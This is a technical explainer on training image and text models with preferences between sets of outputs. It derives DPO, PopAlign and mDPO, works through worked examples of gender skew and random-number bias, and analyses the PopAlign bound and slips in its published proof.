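# Training generative models on preferences between sets of outputs

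## Why some preferences need more than one output

In preference training, developers adjust a generative model using judgements about its outputs. The model, which may produce text or images, works partly at random, so the same prompt can give different outputs. Usually, a judge (a person or another model) compares two outputs for the same prompt and picks the better one, and an algorithm then makes the model more likely to produce outputs like it. In set-level preference training, the judge compares two sets of outputs for the same prompt and picks the better set.

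Some faults do not show in any single output. In *PopAlign*, Li, Singh and Grover (2024) gave the prompt "doctor" to SDXL, an openly available image model, and counted 6 women among 100 images. For "engineer" they counted none. Each image may be a good picture of a doctor, and a judge comparing a well-drawn man with a well-drawn woman has no reason to prefer either. The fault is the ratio of 94 men to 6 women, which a judge cannot see by comparing two images.

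Newer models still show the skew, though it varies a good deal. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, generated 8,000 images of people in 20 occupations with four generations of Stable Diffusion, including SDXL, and used a classifier to label apparent gender. The share of men was 77.0% in the oldest version, 77.3% in the next, 81.0% in SDXL and 70.1% in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. The models' output also differs from the labour market. Women make up 92% of American hairdressers and cosmetologists, but 31% of SDXL's hair stylists. In a check on five occupations, OpenAI's GPT-image-1 produced 68.5% men, compared with 84.5% for the open models, but the check used 100 images and a single wording of the prompt. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025) tested six open-weight models, most of them newer. It reports that every nurse was a woman in all six and most surgeons were men, though one model,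 FLUX.1-dev, leaned towards women in most roles.

The same problem occurs in text, where it is clearer because nobody can dispute what the right balance is. *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request for a random whole number from 0 to 9. Neither 3 nor 5 is a better answer than the other, but a model that answers 7 nearly every time has still failed. Models do roughly this. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026), OpenAI's gpt-4o answered 7 in 97% of 200 calls asking for a random integer from 1 to 10.

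Counts like that are noisy because they come from sampling. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, avoided the noise by computing the probability that a model gives to each number. A language model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to each possible next token, so one can calculate the probability of a short answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. Among instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow requests, 7 was the most probable answer for the range 1 to 10 in 28 of 33 set-ups. People also lean towards 7, but less strongly. In pooled surveys that Ansari cites, 28.4% of 1,770 respondents chose it when asked for a digit.

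At least one model, gpt-4o, can state a distribution correctly even when it fails to sample from it. When Jang and colleagues asked it to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, it answered A in all 200 calls, but when asked once to state the distribution, it gave 0.70 and 0.30. According to *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026), sufficiently strong models can produce fairly random numbers if they run code or work through a generator algorithm step by step, though this takes considerable computation. The random-digit task is therefore useful mainly as a test case with a known answer. For images of doctors, Li and colleagues describe a workaround called Fair Diffusion, which adds editing instructions during generation without training the model, but it relies on a table of biases that somebody has already identified.

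A sample-level preference is a judgement that one output is better than another for the same prompt, and a set-level preference is the same kind of judgement about two sets of outputs. The population of outputs is everything the model could produce for a prompt, along with the probability of each output. A set is a finite sample of k outputs from that population.

The faults described above are in a model's whole population of outputs, and a judge who sees a set has only a sample of it. Suppose one model draws women 6% of the time and another draws them half the time. Either could easily produce a single picture of a man, with probability 0.94 for the first and 0.5 for the second. Five men in a row have probability 0.94⁵, about 0.73, from the first and 0.5⁵, about 0.03, from the second, a ratio of more than twenty to one. Even so, the balanced model will produce such a set about once in 32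 tries, and a judge who marks it down is then penalizing it for chance. Larger sets give better evidence, but the improvement is slow. Even Li and colleagues' count of 6 in 100 is compatible with a true share of anything from about 3% to 12%.

### From a comparison to a loss

Methods for set-level preferences start from the mathematics of sample-level preferences. Nearly all of them build on the version in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which has three steps.

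The first is a model of how judges choose. Suppose that every output $y$ for a prompt $x$ has a reward $r(x,y)$, a number for how good it is. The Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians devised in the 1950s for paired comparisons, makes the probability of preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depend only on the difference between the rewards:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

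Equal rewards give a preference probability of 0.5. The probability of preferring the higher-reward option is 0.73 when the rewards differ by 1 and 0.95 when they differ by 3. Adding the same amount to every reward for a prompt doesn't change these probabilities.

The second step states what training should achieve. Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model being trained, the policy, gives to output $y$; $\theta$ stands for its adjustable weights. Write $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model, a frozen copy from before the training. The goal is

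$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's outputs. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model, and β sets its strength. The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over the policy's outputs. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. Without the penalty, training would push the policy toward outputs with high rewards in regions where the reward is no longer reliable, because it was learned from a limited number of comparisons.

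This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The formula scales each of the reference model's probabilities up or down according to reward, then divides by $Z(x)$ so that they add up to one. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every output the model could produce, so nobody can compute it for whole texts or images.

The third step gets rid of it. Solving the last equation for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The awkward term depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both outputs in a comparison, and Bradley-Terry only looks at the difference. It cancels. Substituting the policy for $\pi^*$ and asking for the policy under which the recorded choices are most probable leads to the loss of Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO. With $h_\theta(x,y)$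 as shorthand for the log-ratio of output $y$, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)\big]\Big)\Big].$$

Here $y_w$ is the output the judge preferred, $y_l$ is the one that lost, and the average is over the recorded comparisons. β times the log-ratio replaces a separate reward model.

At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5 = 0.693$. Suppose that after some training the policy gives the winner 1.5 times the probability that the reference model gave it, and the loser half. The log-ratios are then 0.405 and −0.693, a difference of 1.099. With β = 0.1, the input to σ is 0.110, its output is 0.527, and the loss is 0.640. With β = 1, the same policy would have a loss of 0.288. When β is small, the policy must therefore move further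 from the reference model to reach a low loss. Rafailov and colleagues also show that each pair's gradient is weighted in proportion to σ of the loser's implicit reward minus the winner's, so the weight shrinks as the policy gets the pair right. In this example, with β = 0.1, that value of σ has dropped from 0.5 to 0.473.

### What a tie teaches the model

Nothing in this machinery forbids showing it doctors. One can collect pairs with a man in one picture and a woman in the other and ask judges to choose. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, work out where that leads. If there are only two possible outcomes and judges prefer the first with probability p, the best policy under the objective above has odds

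$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

For example, the two outcomes could be "man" and "woman", with reference odds of 94 to 6. If judges are indifferent between them, p = 0.5 and the factor in brackets is one, so the odds stay at 94 to 6. Training on honest sample-level labels therefore leaves the bias unchanged.

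Even a slight preference among the judges, however, can change the proportions a lot. Suppose judges pick the man 55% of the time, perhaps because the model draws men a little better, and β is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds in favour of men by 7.4, and men appear in over 99% of the pictures. If 56.8% of the labels favour the woman instead, the policy ends at an even split. But those labels would be false, because no judge believes that a picture of a woman doctor is the better picture. The result also depends on β. With the same labels and β halved to 0.05, the model draws women 94% of the time. Anyone using this method has to know the reference model's odds in advance and choose a false preference of exactly the right strength for each prompt.

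Slocum and colleagues make a stronger claim, that even a person with no strong preference between two synonyms would end up with a model that uses one of them nearly always. Their formula does not quite imply this, because an exact tie leaves the reference model's odds unchanged. One synonym comes to dominate only if the person slightly prefers it or the reference model already favors it. But β is commonly set between 0.01 and 0.1, and at 0.01 a preference split of 51 to 49 multiplies the odds of the preferred word by about 55, so the claim is close to right in practice. It also fits their finding that a language model they trained with DPO kept reusing the same name for the doctor when asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative.

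Preference training does not appear to account for all of this. OLMo-2 is a language model whose developers released a checkpoint after every stage of training, and Jang and colleagues measured each one on five tasks that call for random answers. They used total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move for the model's answers to match the target. It was 0.236 after the initial training, 0.321 after fine-tuning on example answers, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after a last stage of reinforcement learning, so DPO accounts for a bit less than half of the rise. Mistral-7B, whose published recipe contains no reinforcement learning from human feedback, shows a similar gap between its base and tuned versions. Ansari's exact figures show that instruction tuning as a whole made the answers less even in all 15 pairs of models. In one pair (gemma-3-4b, for numbers from 1 to 30),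 the probability of 17 rose from about one in thirty to 0.9996. The DPO formula establishes only that once a population is lopsided, comparing its members one against one provides no training signal to correct the imbalance.

### Image models and the missing probability

The DPO loss needs $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the probability of a finished output. For text, this is the product of token probabilities, which Ansari used. Most current image models are diffusion models, for which this probability can't be computed directly. Developers train them by adding random noise to real images in many small steps until only noise is left, while a neural network learns to predict the noise so that it can be removed. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the prompt. One can compute the probability of each step but not of the finished image, because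 that is a sum over the vast number of sequences of partly denoised images that could have led to it. As Li and colleagues explain, the standard solution is Diffusion-DPO, which Wallace and colleagues proposed in 2023. It assigns the reward to the whole sequence of steps, then trains on a bound that needs only one step at a time. Any set-level method for images inherits this approximation and adds another.

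### Four things that go by the name of group preference

"Group", "population" and "distributional" preferences have several senses in this literature. Li and colleagues call a finite set of images a population, and Wang and colleagues call a set of responses a group. Both terms mean several outputs for one prompt, which a judge compares as a whole with several others, as in the set-level preference defined above.

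A ranked list expresses preferences between individual samples, not between sets. A ranking of ten digits, for example, has to put 3 above or below 5. Rafailov and colleagues note that DPO extends to such rankings through the Plackett-Luce model, which generalises Bradley-Terry to more than two items.

*Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport* (2024) uses "distributional preference" to mean that the pooled rewards (log-ratios) of preferred responses should be higher at every percentile than those of rejected responses. Wang and colleagues point out that this method works across all prompts jointly, whereas their own method concerns outputs for the same prompt. A model could meet the pooled condition and still draw only male doctors.

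Finally, the group may consist of people. *A-IPO* (2025) summarises Group Distributional Preference Optimization, a method by Yao and colleagues in which the model first predicts how beliefs are distributed across a population and then writes a response to fit one of those beliefs. The difficulty in this setting is that people can have firm sample-level preferences that conflict with each other. The random digit involves no such conflict, because everyone is indifferent between a 3 and a 5 and can see that a page of sevens is wrong.

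## The set-level loss and what it can express

PopAlign, by Li and colleagues, and mDPO (multi-sample DPO), by Wang and colleagues, extend DPO to set-level preferences by keeping its derivation and replacing each single output with a set. PopAlign is for images, while Wang and colleagues work mostly with text. The two methods start from almost the same loss, though Wang and colleagues learned of PopAlign only while finishing their own paper.

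### From one output to a set

Let $S = \{y_1, \dots, y_k\}$ be a set of k outputs for the prompt $x$. Repeats are allowed, so {A, A} is a set. Let $r(x,S)$ be a reward for the set as a whole. Bradley-Terry then reads

$$p(S_w \succ S_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,S_w) - r(x,S_l)\big),$$

where $S_w$ is the winning set and $S_l$ the losing set. This is where a preference for balance can enter, because the reward of a set need not have anything to do with the merits of its members. It can be high for five men and five women and low for ten men.

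The training goal and its exact solution carry over too, with the average reward and the KL penalty now taken over sets. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,S) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(S \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(S \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The term with $Z(x)$ cancels as before.

What remains is to compute the probability of a set. An image or language model normally draws each output without looking at the others, so the probability of the set is the product of the members' probabilities. (The set {A, B} can arise in two orders, which doubles its probability, but the factor of two is the same for the policy and the reference model and drops out of the ratio.) The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and with $h_\theta(x,y)$ for the log-ratio of one output the loss becomes

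$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sum}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\sum_{i=1}^{k} h_\theta(x,y_{w,i}) - \sum_{i=1}^{k} h_\theta(x,y_{l,i})\right]\right)\right].$$

When each set contains one output (k = 1), the set-level loss is ordinary DPO. For larger k, the model has to process 2k outputs for every comparison. Li and colleagues avoid this with a bound that needs only single outputs, and Wang and colleagues estimate the loss from a few outputs per set.

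### Sum or average

PopAlign starts from the sum of the log-ratios in a set. mDPO divides this sum by the size of the set, k, so that a set's score is its average log-ratio. Wang and colleagues do this by replacing the product of probabilities with its geometric mean, so that set size doesn't affect the result.

When the loss sums the log-ratios in each set, the size of the sets affects the gradient. Suppose β is 1 and every winning output has a log-ratio 0.8 higher than every losing output. Comparing one winner with one loser gives σ(0.8) = 0.69, so the gradient is still substantial. Comparing ten winners with ten losers gives σ(8) = 0.9997, and the gradient almost vanishes. Averaging the log-ratios instead gives 0.69 in both cases.

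The two forms differ only in β, since the average form with a given β is the sum form with β/k. One can also read the difference as a choice of penalty. When the draws are independent, the KL divergence for a set of k outputs is exactly k times the divergence for one output. Li and colleagues define the penalty on the whole set, while Wang and colleagues define it on the model's distribution over single outputs, which makes it k times weaker at the same β. The geometric mean is not a probability. For example, if A has probability 0.9 and B has 0.1, the geometric means of the four ordered pairs add up to 1.6. This doesn't affect the loss, because the loss uses only ratios.

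Comparing reported values of β therefore requires converting them to the same form. Wang and colleagues used β = 0.01 with k = 5 for random numbers, which is equivalent to 0.002 in the sum form. For images, they used β = 1,000 with k = 6, equivalent to about 167. Li and colleagues settled on β = 5,000 for SDXL, but the bound they train on absorbs further constants into β, so this conversion does not apply.

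### Why a mixed set cannot score highest

DPO's closed form assumes that the policy can be any distribution, which at set level means any distribution over sets, including one that produces {A, B} every time. A model that draws its outputs independently can't do that. If it produces B with probability q and A with probability 1 − q, a pair contains both with probability 2q(1 − q), which is never more than one half. Writing the set's probability as a product therefore rules out most of the distributions that the closed form assumes are available.

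It also restricts the reward. After the substitution, the score that the loss assigns to a set is β times the sum of its members' log-ratios, plus a constant. This is an additive set reward: each output brings its own score $s(y)$ and the set's score is the total. No such score can rank {A, B} above both {A, A} and {B, B}. To beat {A, A} it would need

$$s(A) + s(B) > 2s(A), \quad\text{so}\quad s(B) > s(A),$$

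and to beat {B, B} it would need

$$s(A) + s(B) > 2s(B), \quad\text{so}\quad s(A) > s(B).$$

Both cannot hold. The mixed pair always scores exactly halfway between the two uniform ones.

Even with larger sets, the additive score can't make a mixed set the unique best. If a set of k outputs has n copies of B and the rest are A, its score is $k\,s(A) + n\,(s(B) - s(A))$. This is linear in n, so it is either highest at n = 0 or n = k, or the same for every n. For the random digits, the best-scoring set of ten is ten copies of the highest-scoring digit, or else every set ties. Wang and colleagues note that their definition of a group extends to a whole distribution. The score is then the expected log-ratio under that distribution, which is still linear in the probabilities, so an even distribution can't be the unique best either. Dividing by k or changing β only rescales the score.

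This limit applies to both methods because they define a set as separate draws. A language model that writes both answers in a single reply is not subject to it, since the second answer can depend on the first.

### A worked example

An additive score can't express a preference for balance, but a model trained with one may still end up balanced. Whether it does depends on factors other than that preference. The derivation below assumes that the model can assign any probabilities to A and B and that training continues until the loss reaches its minimum.

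The reference model gives A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.1, and k is 2. The winning set is always {A, B}. The losing sets come from the reference model, so 81% of them are {A, A}, 18% are {A, B} and 1% are {B, B}. Let $d$ be the log-ratio of B minus the log-ratio of A. In the sum form, the winner's score exceeds the loser's by βd when the loser is {A, A}, by nothing when it is {A, B}, and by −βd when it is {B, B}. Apart from a constant, the loss is

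$$-\,0.81 \log \sigma(\beta d) - 0.01 \log \sigma(-\beta d).$$

It is lowest when $\sigma(\beta d) = 0.81/0.82$, which means $\beta d = \log 81 \approx 4.39$. The reference odds of B to A are 1 to 9, so the trained policy has odds

$$\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi(A)} = \frac{1}{9} \cdot 81^{1/\beta}.$$

For the same judges' preference, the result depends on β. At β = 1, the odds of B are 9 to 1, a share of 0.9, so the bias has flipped. The model still produces a mixed pair 18% of the time, as it did before training. At β = 2, the share of B is 0.5. At β = 5, it is about 0.21, so the model has moved only part of the way to an even split.

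The policy is balanced at β = 2 only because that value happens to stop its shift toward B at a share of 0.5. At that point, its implicit rewards are −2.35 for {A, A}, 2.04 for {A, B} and 6.44 for {B, B}, so the loss still hasn't taught it to prefer mixed sets over two Bs.

β = 2 works more generally than one might expect. Suppose k is any even number and every winning set is exactly half B. Losing sets with m too few Bs are then $81^m$ times as common as losing sets with m too many, and the value $\beta d = \log 81$ satisfies every such pair at once. In the sum form the answer therefore doesn't depend on k. The same argument holds for other starting odds. A model that draws 94 men and 6 women would end at 94% women with β = 1, an even split with β = 2 and 16% women with β = 5. In the average form, balance needs β = 2k, which is 4 for pairs and 12 for sets of six. So although averaging keeps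 the scores on one scale, in this example it makes the final proportions depend on the size of the set.

Making half the losing sets {A, A} and half {B, B}, with everything else unchanged, is arguably the clearest way to express the preference, because both kinds of lopsided set then appear equally often. The loss becomes $-0.5 \log \sigma(\beta d) - 0.5 \log \sigma(-\beta d)$, which is lowest at d = 0. Training therefore leaves the model unchanged, whatever β is, and B keeps its share of 0.1.

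The result also depends on how the winning sets are chosen. Suppose each member of a winning set is drawn independently from an even split, so that a quarter of the winning sets are {A, A} and a quarter are {B, B}. If the losing sets again come from the reference model, the minimum moves to $\beta d = \log 9$, and the model is now balanced at β = 1. The table gives the final share of B in each case, starting from 0.10.

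| β | Winners always {A, B}, losers from the reference model, sum form | Same data, average form | Winners always {A, B}, losers half {A, A} and half {B, B} | Winners random from an even split, losers from the reference model, sum form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.999 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

The image experiments of Wang and colleagues resemble the first case more than the last. Each winning set has six portraits, one for every combination of two genders and three races, and the losing images come from the original Stable Diffusion 1.5. Li and colleagues likewise generate the losing sets from the plain prompt ("engineer") and the winning sets from prompts that name an identity ("female engineer"), because the model almost never produces a balanced set by itself. Both choices push the model strongly away from the majority.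 A dataset with equal numbers of all-male and all-female losing sets would remove that push.

Finite data creates a further problem. In the example, only one losing set in a hundred is {B, B}, and only these sets stop B's share from rising to 1. A dataset of 100 comparisons has a 37% chance of containing none. The loss then keeps falling as B's share rises towards 1, for every β, so training has no balanced minimum to reach and the final model depends on when the developer stops. This problem is worse with larger sets. With k = 10, fewer than one losing set in 6,000 has more Bs than As.

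Wang and colleagues also give a version based on Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO. IPO replaces the log-sigmoid with a squared distance, which pulls the winner's lead in log-ratio towards a fixed target of 1/(2τ), where τ plays a role similar to β. The set version, mIPO, uses the average log-ratio of each set. In the A/B example, mIPO has a finite minimum even if {B, B} never appears, because the loss penalizes overshooting the target as much as undershooting it. The other difficulties remain. If the losing sets come from the reference model, the result is balanced only near τ = 0.44. At τ = 0.1, the value Wang and colleagues used for random numbers, B's share would be above 0.999. If the losing sets are split evenly between {A, A} and {B, B}, the model again does not change.

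### How the choice of comparisons shapes the result

Recent theory on single responses explains why the data has this much influence. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) prove that when the policy can't express the true reward, DPO finds the expressible reward that best matches the judges' choice probabilities. The match is weighted by how often each comparison appears in the data, so changing those frequencies can change which reward DPO finds. If the policy can express the true reward, the weights make no difference.

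In the paper's example, three responses have rewards 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter, which can raise the first response's probability only by lowering the second's. Most of the comparisons are between the first and third responses. The first usually wins, so training raises its probability and lowers that of the second, the best of the three. With β = 10 and practically all the data on that comparison, the average reward falls from 2 to about 1.97, even though the labels contain no errors and the data is unlimited. The paper derives its results for large β, where the policy stays near the reference model.

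Gopalan and colleagues do not discuss sets, but the A/B example fits their account. Independent draws cannot express a reward that ranks {A, B} highest, so the frequencies of {A, A} and {B, B} among the losing sets determine the result. With β below 1, the example also reproduces the loss of reward, because the policy overshoots so far that mixed pairs become rarer than at the start. Maximising the set reward directly, with the same penalty and independent draws, could not lower the reward. B's share would rise towards one half and stop there or earlier, since any further move would make mixed pairs rarer and increase the penalty. Gopalan and colleagues propose a remedy, AuxDPO, which adds adjustable terms to the loss to absorb the part of the reward that the policy can't express. They tested it on single responses.

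The effect depends equally on the winning outputs. According to *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), DPO in effect learns a reward defined by the distributions of chosen and rejected responses, whether or not judges follow Bradley-Terry. The last column of the table is an example. B makes up 50% of the winning outputs and 10% of the losing ones, a ratio of 5, while A makes up 50% and 90%, a ratio of 5/9. Dividing B's ratio by A's gives 9, and at β = 1 training multiplies the odds of B by exactly that factor.

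Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, ask how the result depends on which responses the developer chooses to compare. For IPO they give the optimum in closed form. In the notation used here, the probability of a response is proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \cdot e^{\,w(y)/\beta},$$

where $w(y)$ is the response's average win rate against the responses in the comparison data. (Their own β is the inverse of this one.) A win rate depends on the opponents. Suppose response 1 beats both 2 and 3 in 60% of comparisons, and 2 beats 3 in 95%. If 90% of the opponents are response 3 and the rest are split equally, response 2 has a win rate of 0.90 and response 1 has 0.60, so IPO favours the second-best response. If 90% are response 2, the win rates are 0.52 and 0.60 and the order is right.

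They prove that DPO's optimum depends on the sampling, even with unlimited data, unless the judges' preferences follow Bradley-Terry exactly. For IPO, they show that under fairly regular preferences, taking more of the comparisons from highly ranked responses widens the gaps between responses and makes the policy more concentrated. Their result for DPO is in the same direction but weaker.

Even when judges follow Bradley-Terry exactly, the result of set-level training can depend on which sets are compared. Suppose judges prefer a mixed pair to a uniform one 90% of the time and are indifferent between {A, A} and {B, B}. This is an exact Bradley-Terry preference over sets. A policy free to choose any distribution over pairs would reach the same optimum however often each comparison appeared, and at β = 1 it would produce mixed pairs 66% of the time. For a policy limited to independent draws,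 the optimum can change with the comparisons. At β = 1, the probability of B ends at 0.47 if {A, B} is compared with pairs from the reference model, but stays at 0.10 if it is compared equally often with {A, A} and {B, B}. Chen and colleagues assume a policy that can give each response any probability. The set-level version of that assumption requires a policy that can give each set any probability, which independent draws cannot do.

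One response is to repeat the training in rounds, each time taking the losing sets from the current model and using that model as the new reference. A balanced model then stays balanced, because it produces {A, A} and {B, B} equally often and the updates from them cancel. In the A/B example, with the sum form and {A, B} as the winning set, each round multiplies the log-odds by 1 − 2/β. With β = 5, the share of B rises from 0.10 to 0.21, 0.31 and 0.38, and keeps approaching one half. With β = 1, it keeps alternating between 0.9 and 0.1, and with a smaller β the swings grow. Chen and colleagues find similar problems in repeated training on single responses. They prove that the policy can oscillate if preferences are cyclic and can collapse towards one response if preferences are consistent. In both cases the remedies are smaller steps, fewer comparisons from the current model and a reference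 model that stays closer to the original.

### Outputs that appear in no set

The loss compares sets of equal size, so adding the same amount to every log-ratio in them does not change the loss. It therefore determines the odds between A and B but not their total probability. A policy that gives A and B a probability of 0.25 each, and the remaining 0.5 to an output no judge saw, has the same loss as one that gives A and B 0.5 each, provided the reference model gave the unseen output some small probability.

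Wang and colleagues saw this problem in random number generation, where models trained without an extra loss term tended to produce numbers outside the requested range. They added the negative log-likelihood of the winning outputs to the loss, which rewards the model for keeping those outputs probable in absolute terms. They added the same term to the single-sample methods they compared against.

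Li and colleagues got a better result in a small test. Their starting distribution had three humps, with weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The outer two represented a common and a rare identity, and the middle one represented unrelated content such as trees. The preference data contained only the outer two. Training with their single-output bound and fine-tuning on the winning samples alone both evened out the outer humps, but only the first kept the middle one. The preference loss does not by itself protect the middle hump, so its survival must depend partly on the path that training took from the reference model. A higher β left more of the original imbalance, as the A/B formula predicts.

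## The bound that lets the loss run on single samples

The exact set-level loss takes a lot of compute for image models because each comparison involves every image in both sets at every denoising step. Models in the Stable Diffusion family usually train with 1,000 noise levels, so comparing two sets of ten images requires 20,000 log-ratios. Each log-ratio takes one pass through the policy and one through the reference model.

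Computing only a few of these terms doesn't directly solve the problem. The gradient of the exact loss is a sum of gradients, one for each image and step, multiplied by a common weight. As in DPO, this weight shrinks as the model gets the comparison right. One randomly chosen term gives an unbiased estimate of the sum but not of the weight, because the weight is a nonlinear function of the total.

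PopAlign instead trains on a lower bound that needs only one image at one step. Li and colleagues ran 750 iterations with two images on each of four GPUs. If each image contributed one step, the whole run used about 6,000 terms, less than a third of the number needed for one exact comparison between two sets of ten images.

### From a full denoising path to one step

PopAlign extends the bound in Diffusion-DPO. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025), from a different group than PopAlign's, sets out that bound before proposing its own variant. The pure noise at the start of generation is $y_T$, and the finished image is $y_0$. The probability of $y_0$ alone is intractable, but the probability of the whole path from $y_T$ to $y_0$ is a product of step probabilities.

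Diffusion-DPO therefore applies the KL penalty to paths instead of finished images. The penalty on paths is never smaller than the penalty on images, so it holds the policy at least as close to the reference model. Write $a_t$ for the log-ratio of a single step:

$$a_t = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{t-1} \mid y_t, x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{t-1} \mid y_t, x)}.$$

The log-ratio of a path is the sum of its $a_t$ over all T steps. A sum of T terms equals the average of T times each term, and this is where Jensen's inequality comes in. It says that for a concave function (one that curves downward), the function of an average is at least as large as the average of the function. The function log σ is concave, so

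$$\log \sigma\Big(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[a_t^w - a_t^l\big]\Big) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \sigma\Big(\beta T \big[a_t^w - a_t^l\big]\Big).$$

The right-hand side is an average over steps, so a randomly chosen step gives an unbiased estimate of it. Each update needs one winning image, one losing image and one noise level.

One difficulty remains. The noisy image $y_t$ should come from the paths by which the model could have produced $y_0$, and sampling those is too hard. The usual substitute is to add noise directly to the finished image, as in ordinary diffusion training. The step log-ratio then becomes a comparison of prediction errors:

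$$a_t \approx -\,\omega_t \Big( \big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(y_t,t)\big\|^2 - \big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(y_t,t)\big\|^2 \Big),$$

where $\epsilon$ is the noise added, $\epsilon_\theta$ and $\epsilon_{\text{ref}}$ are the two networks' predictions of it, and $\omega_t$ is a weight for the noise level. The log-ratio is positive when the policy predicts the noise better than the reference model does. This substitution is an approximation, so strictly speaking the quantity that developers compute is no longer guaranteed to be a bound.

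### From a set to one image

Diffusion-DPO still compares two images in every update, and PopAlign removes that comparison too. Two sets of k images, with T steps per image, give $M = 2kT$ step log-ratios $a_1, \dots, a_M$. Each $a_j$ has a sign $\gamma_j$, which is +1 if its image belongs to the winning set and −1 if it belongs to the losing set. The exact objective for one comparison is $\log \sigma(\beta \sum_j \gamma_j a_j)$.

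Now subtract the same number μ, the normaliser, from every $a_j$. Because the sets are equal in size, half of the signs are positive and half are negative, so μ cancels and the objective keeps its value. Writing the sum as an average and applying Jensen's inequality gives

$$\log \sigma\Big(\beta \sum_{j=1}^{M} \gamma_j a_j\Big) = \log \sigma\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} M\beta\,\gamma_j (a_j - \mu)\Big) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \log \sigma\big(\beta'\,\gamma_j (a_j - \mu)\big), \qquad \beta' = 2kT\beta.$$

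The right-hand side is PopAlign's training objective. To estimate it, one picks a winning or losing set with equal probability, then draws one image from that set and one noise level. One then computes the log-ratio, subtracts μ, multiplies by the sign for that set and applies log σ. If the sets differed in size, μ would not cancel, and the expression would no longer bound the original objective for every choice of μ.

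The value of μ makes no difference to the exact objective, but it does affect the bound, as a later example shows.

### Two slips in the published proof

Li and colleagues derive this objective differently, and their appendix contains two mistakes. They first bound the set comparison by comparisons between single images, then split each of those into a term for the winner and a term for the loser. They write "≤" for the split, but the correct sign is "≥". At the end they treat two expressions as equal, although one has the factor 2kT in front of log σ and the other has it inside.

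A small lemma settles both points. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, prove that for any two numbers u and v,

$$\log \sigma(u + v) > \log \sigma(u) + \log \sigma(v).$$

The "≥" in the lemma holds because $(1+e^{-u})(1+e^{-v})$ equals $1 + e^{-(u+v)}$ plus two positive terms, so splitting a comparison into two parts lowers the total log-sigmoid. Applying the lemma repeatedly shows that $\log \sigma(Mz)$ is at least $M \log \sigma(z)$.

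Raising a lower bound could push it above the objective, but the direct derivation rules this out because it has the constant inside from the start. The paper's final formula is therefore correct, and it is tighter than the line before it. At the start of training, when every log-ratio is zero, the objective and the final formula both equal −0.693, while the version with the constant outside equals −0.693 times M.

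### How loose the bound is

Suppose the sum inside log σ has only two terms, 1.5 and −0.5. The exact objective is log σ(1) = −0.313. The bound multiplies each term by two, giving 3 and −1, and averages log σ(3) = −0.049 and log σ(−1) = −1.313 to get −0.681. If the factor of two multiplied each log σ instead of the term inside it, the average would be −1.175.

The gradients also differ. The exact loss gives both terms the same weight, 0.269, because the weight depends only on their total. The bound gives the first term a weight of 0.047 and the second 0.731, so the sample that the model currently handles worse gets nearly all of the weight. Strong members of a set can make up for weak ones in the exact loss, but the bound treats each member separately, so the gradient from a picture of a woman doctor is the same whether the other pictures in her set show men or women.

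If one of the two terms comes from a winning image and the other from a losing image, a better μ can make the bound equal the objective. Raising β′μ by 2 lowers the winner's term from 3 to 1 and raises the loser's from −1 to 1, so the two terms match. With more images per set, μ can make the two groups' averages equal but can't remove the spread within each group, which makes the bound loose. If the log-ratios vary by the same amount from image to image, doubling k doubles the spread of the scaled terms.

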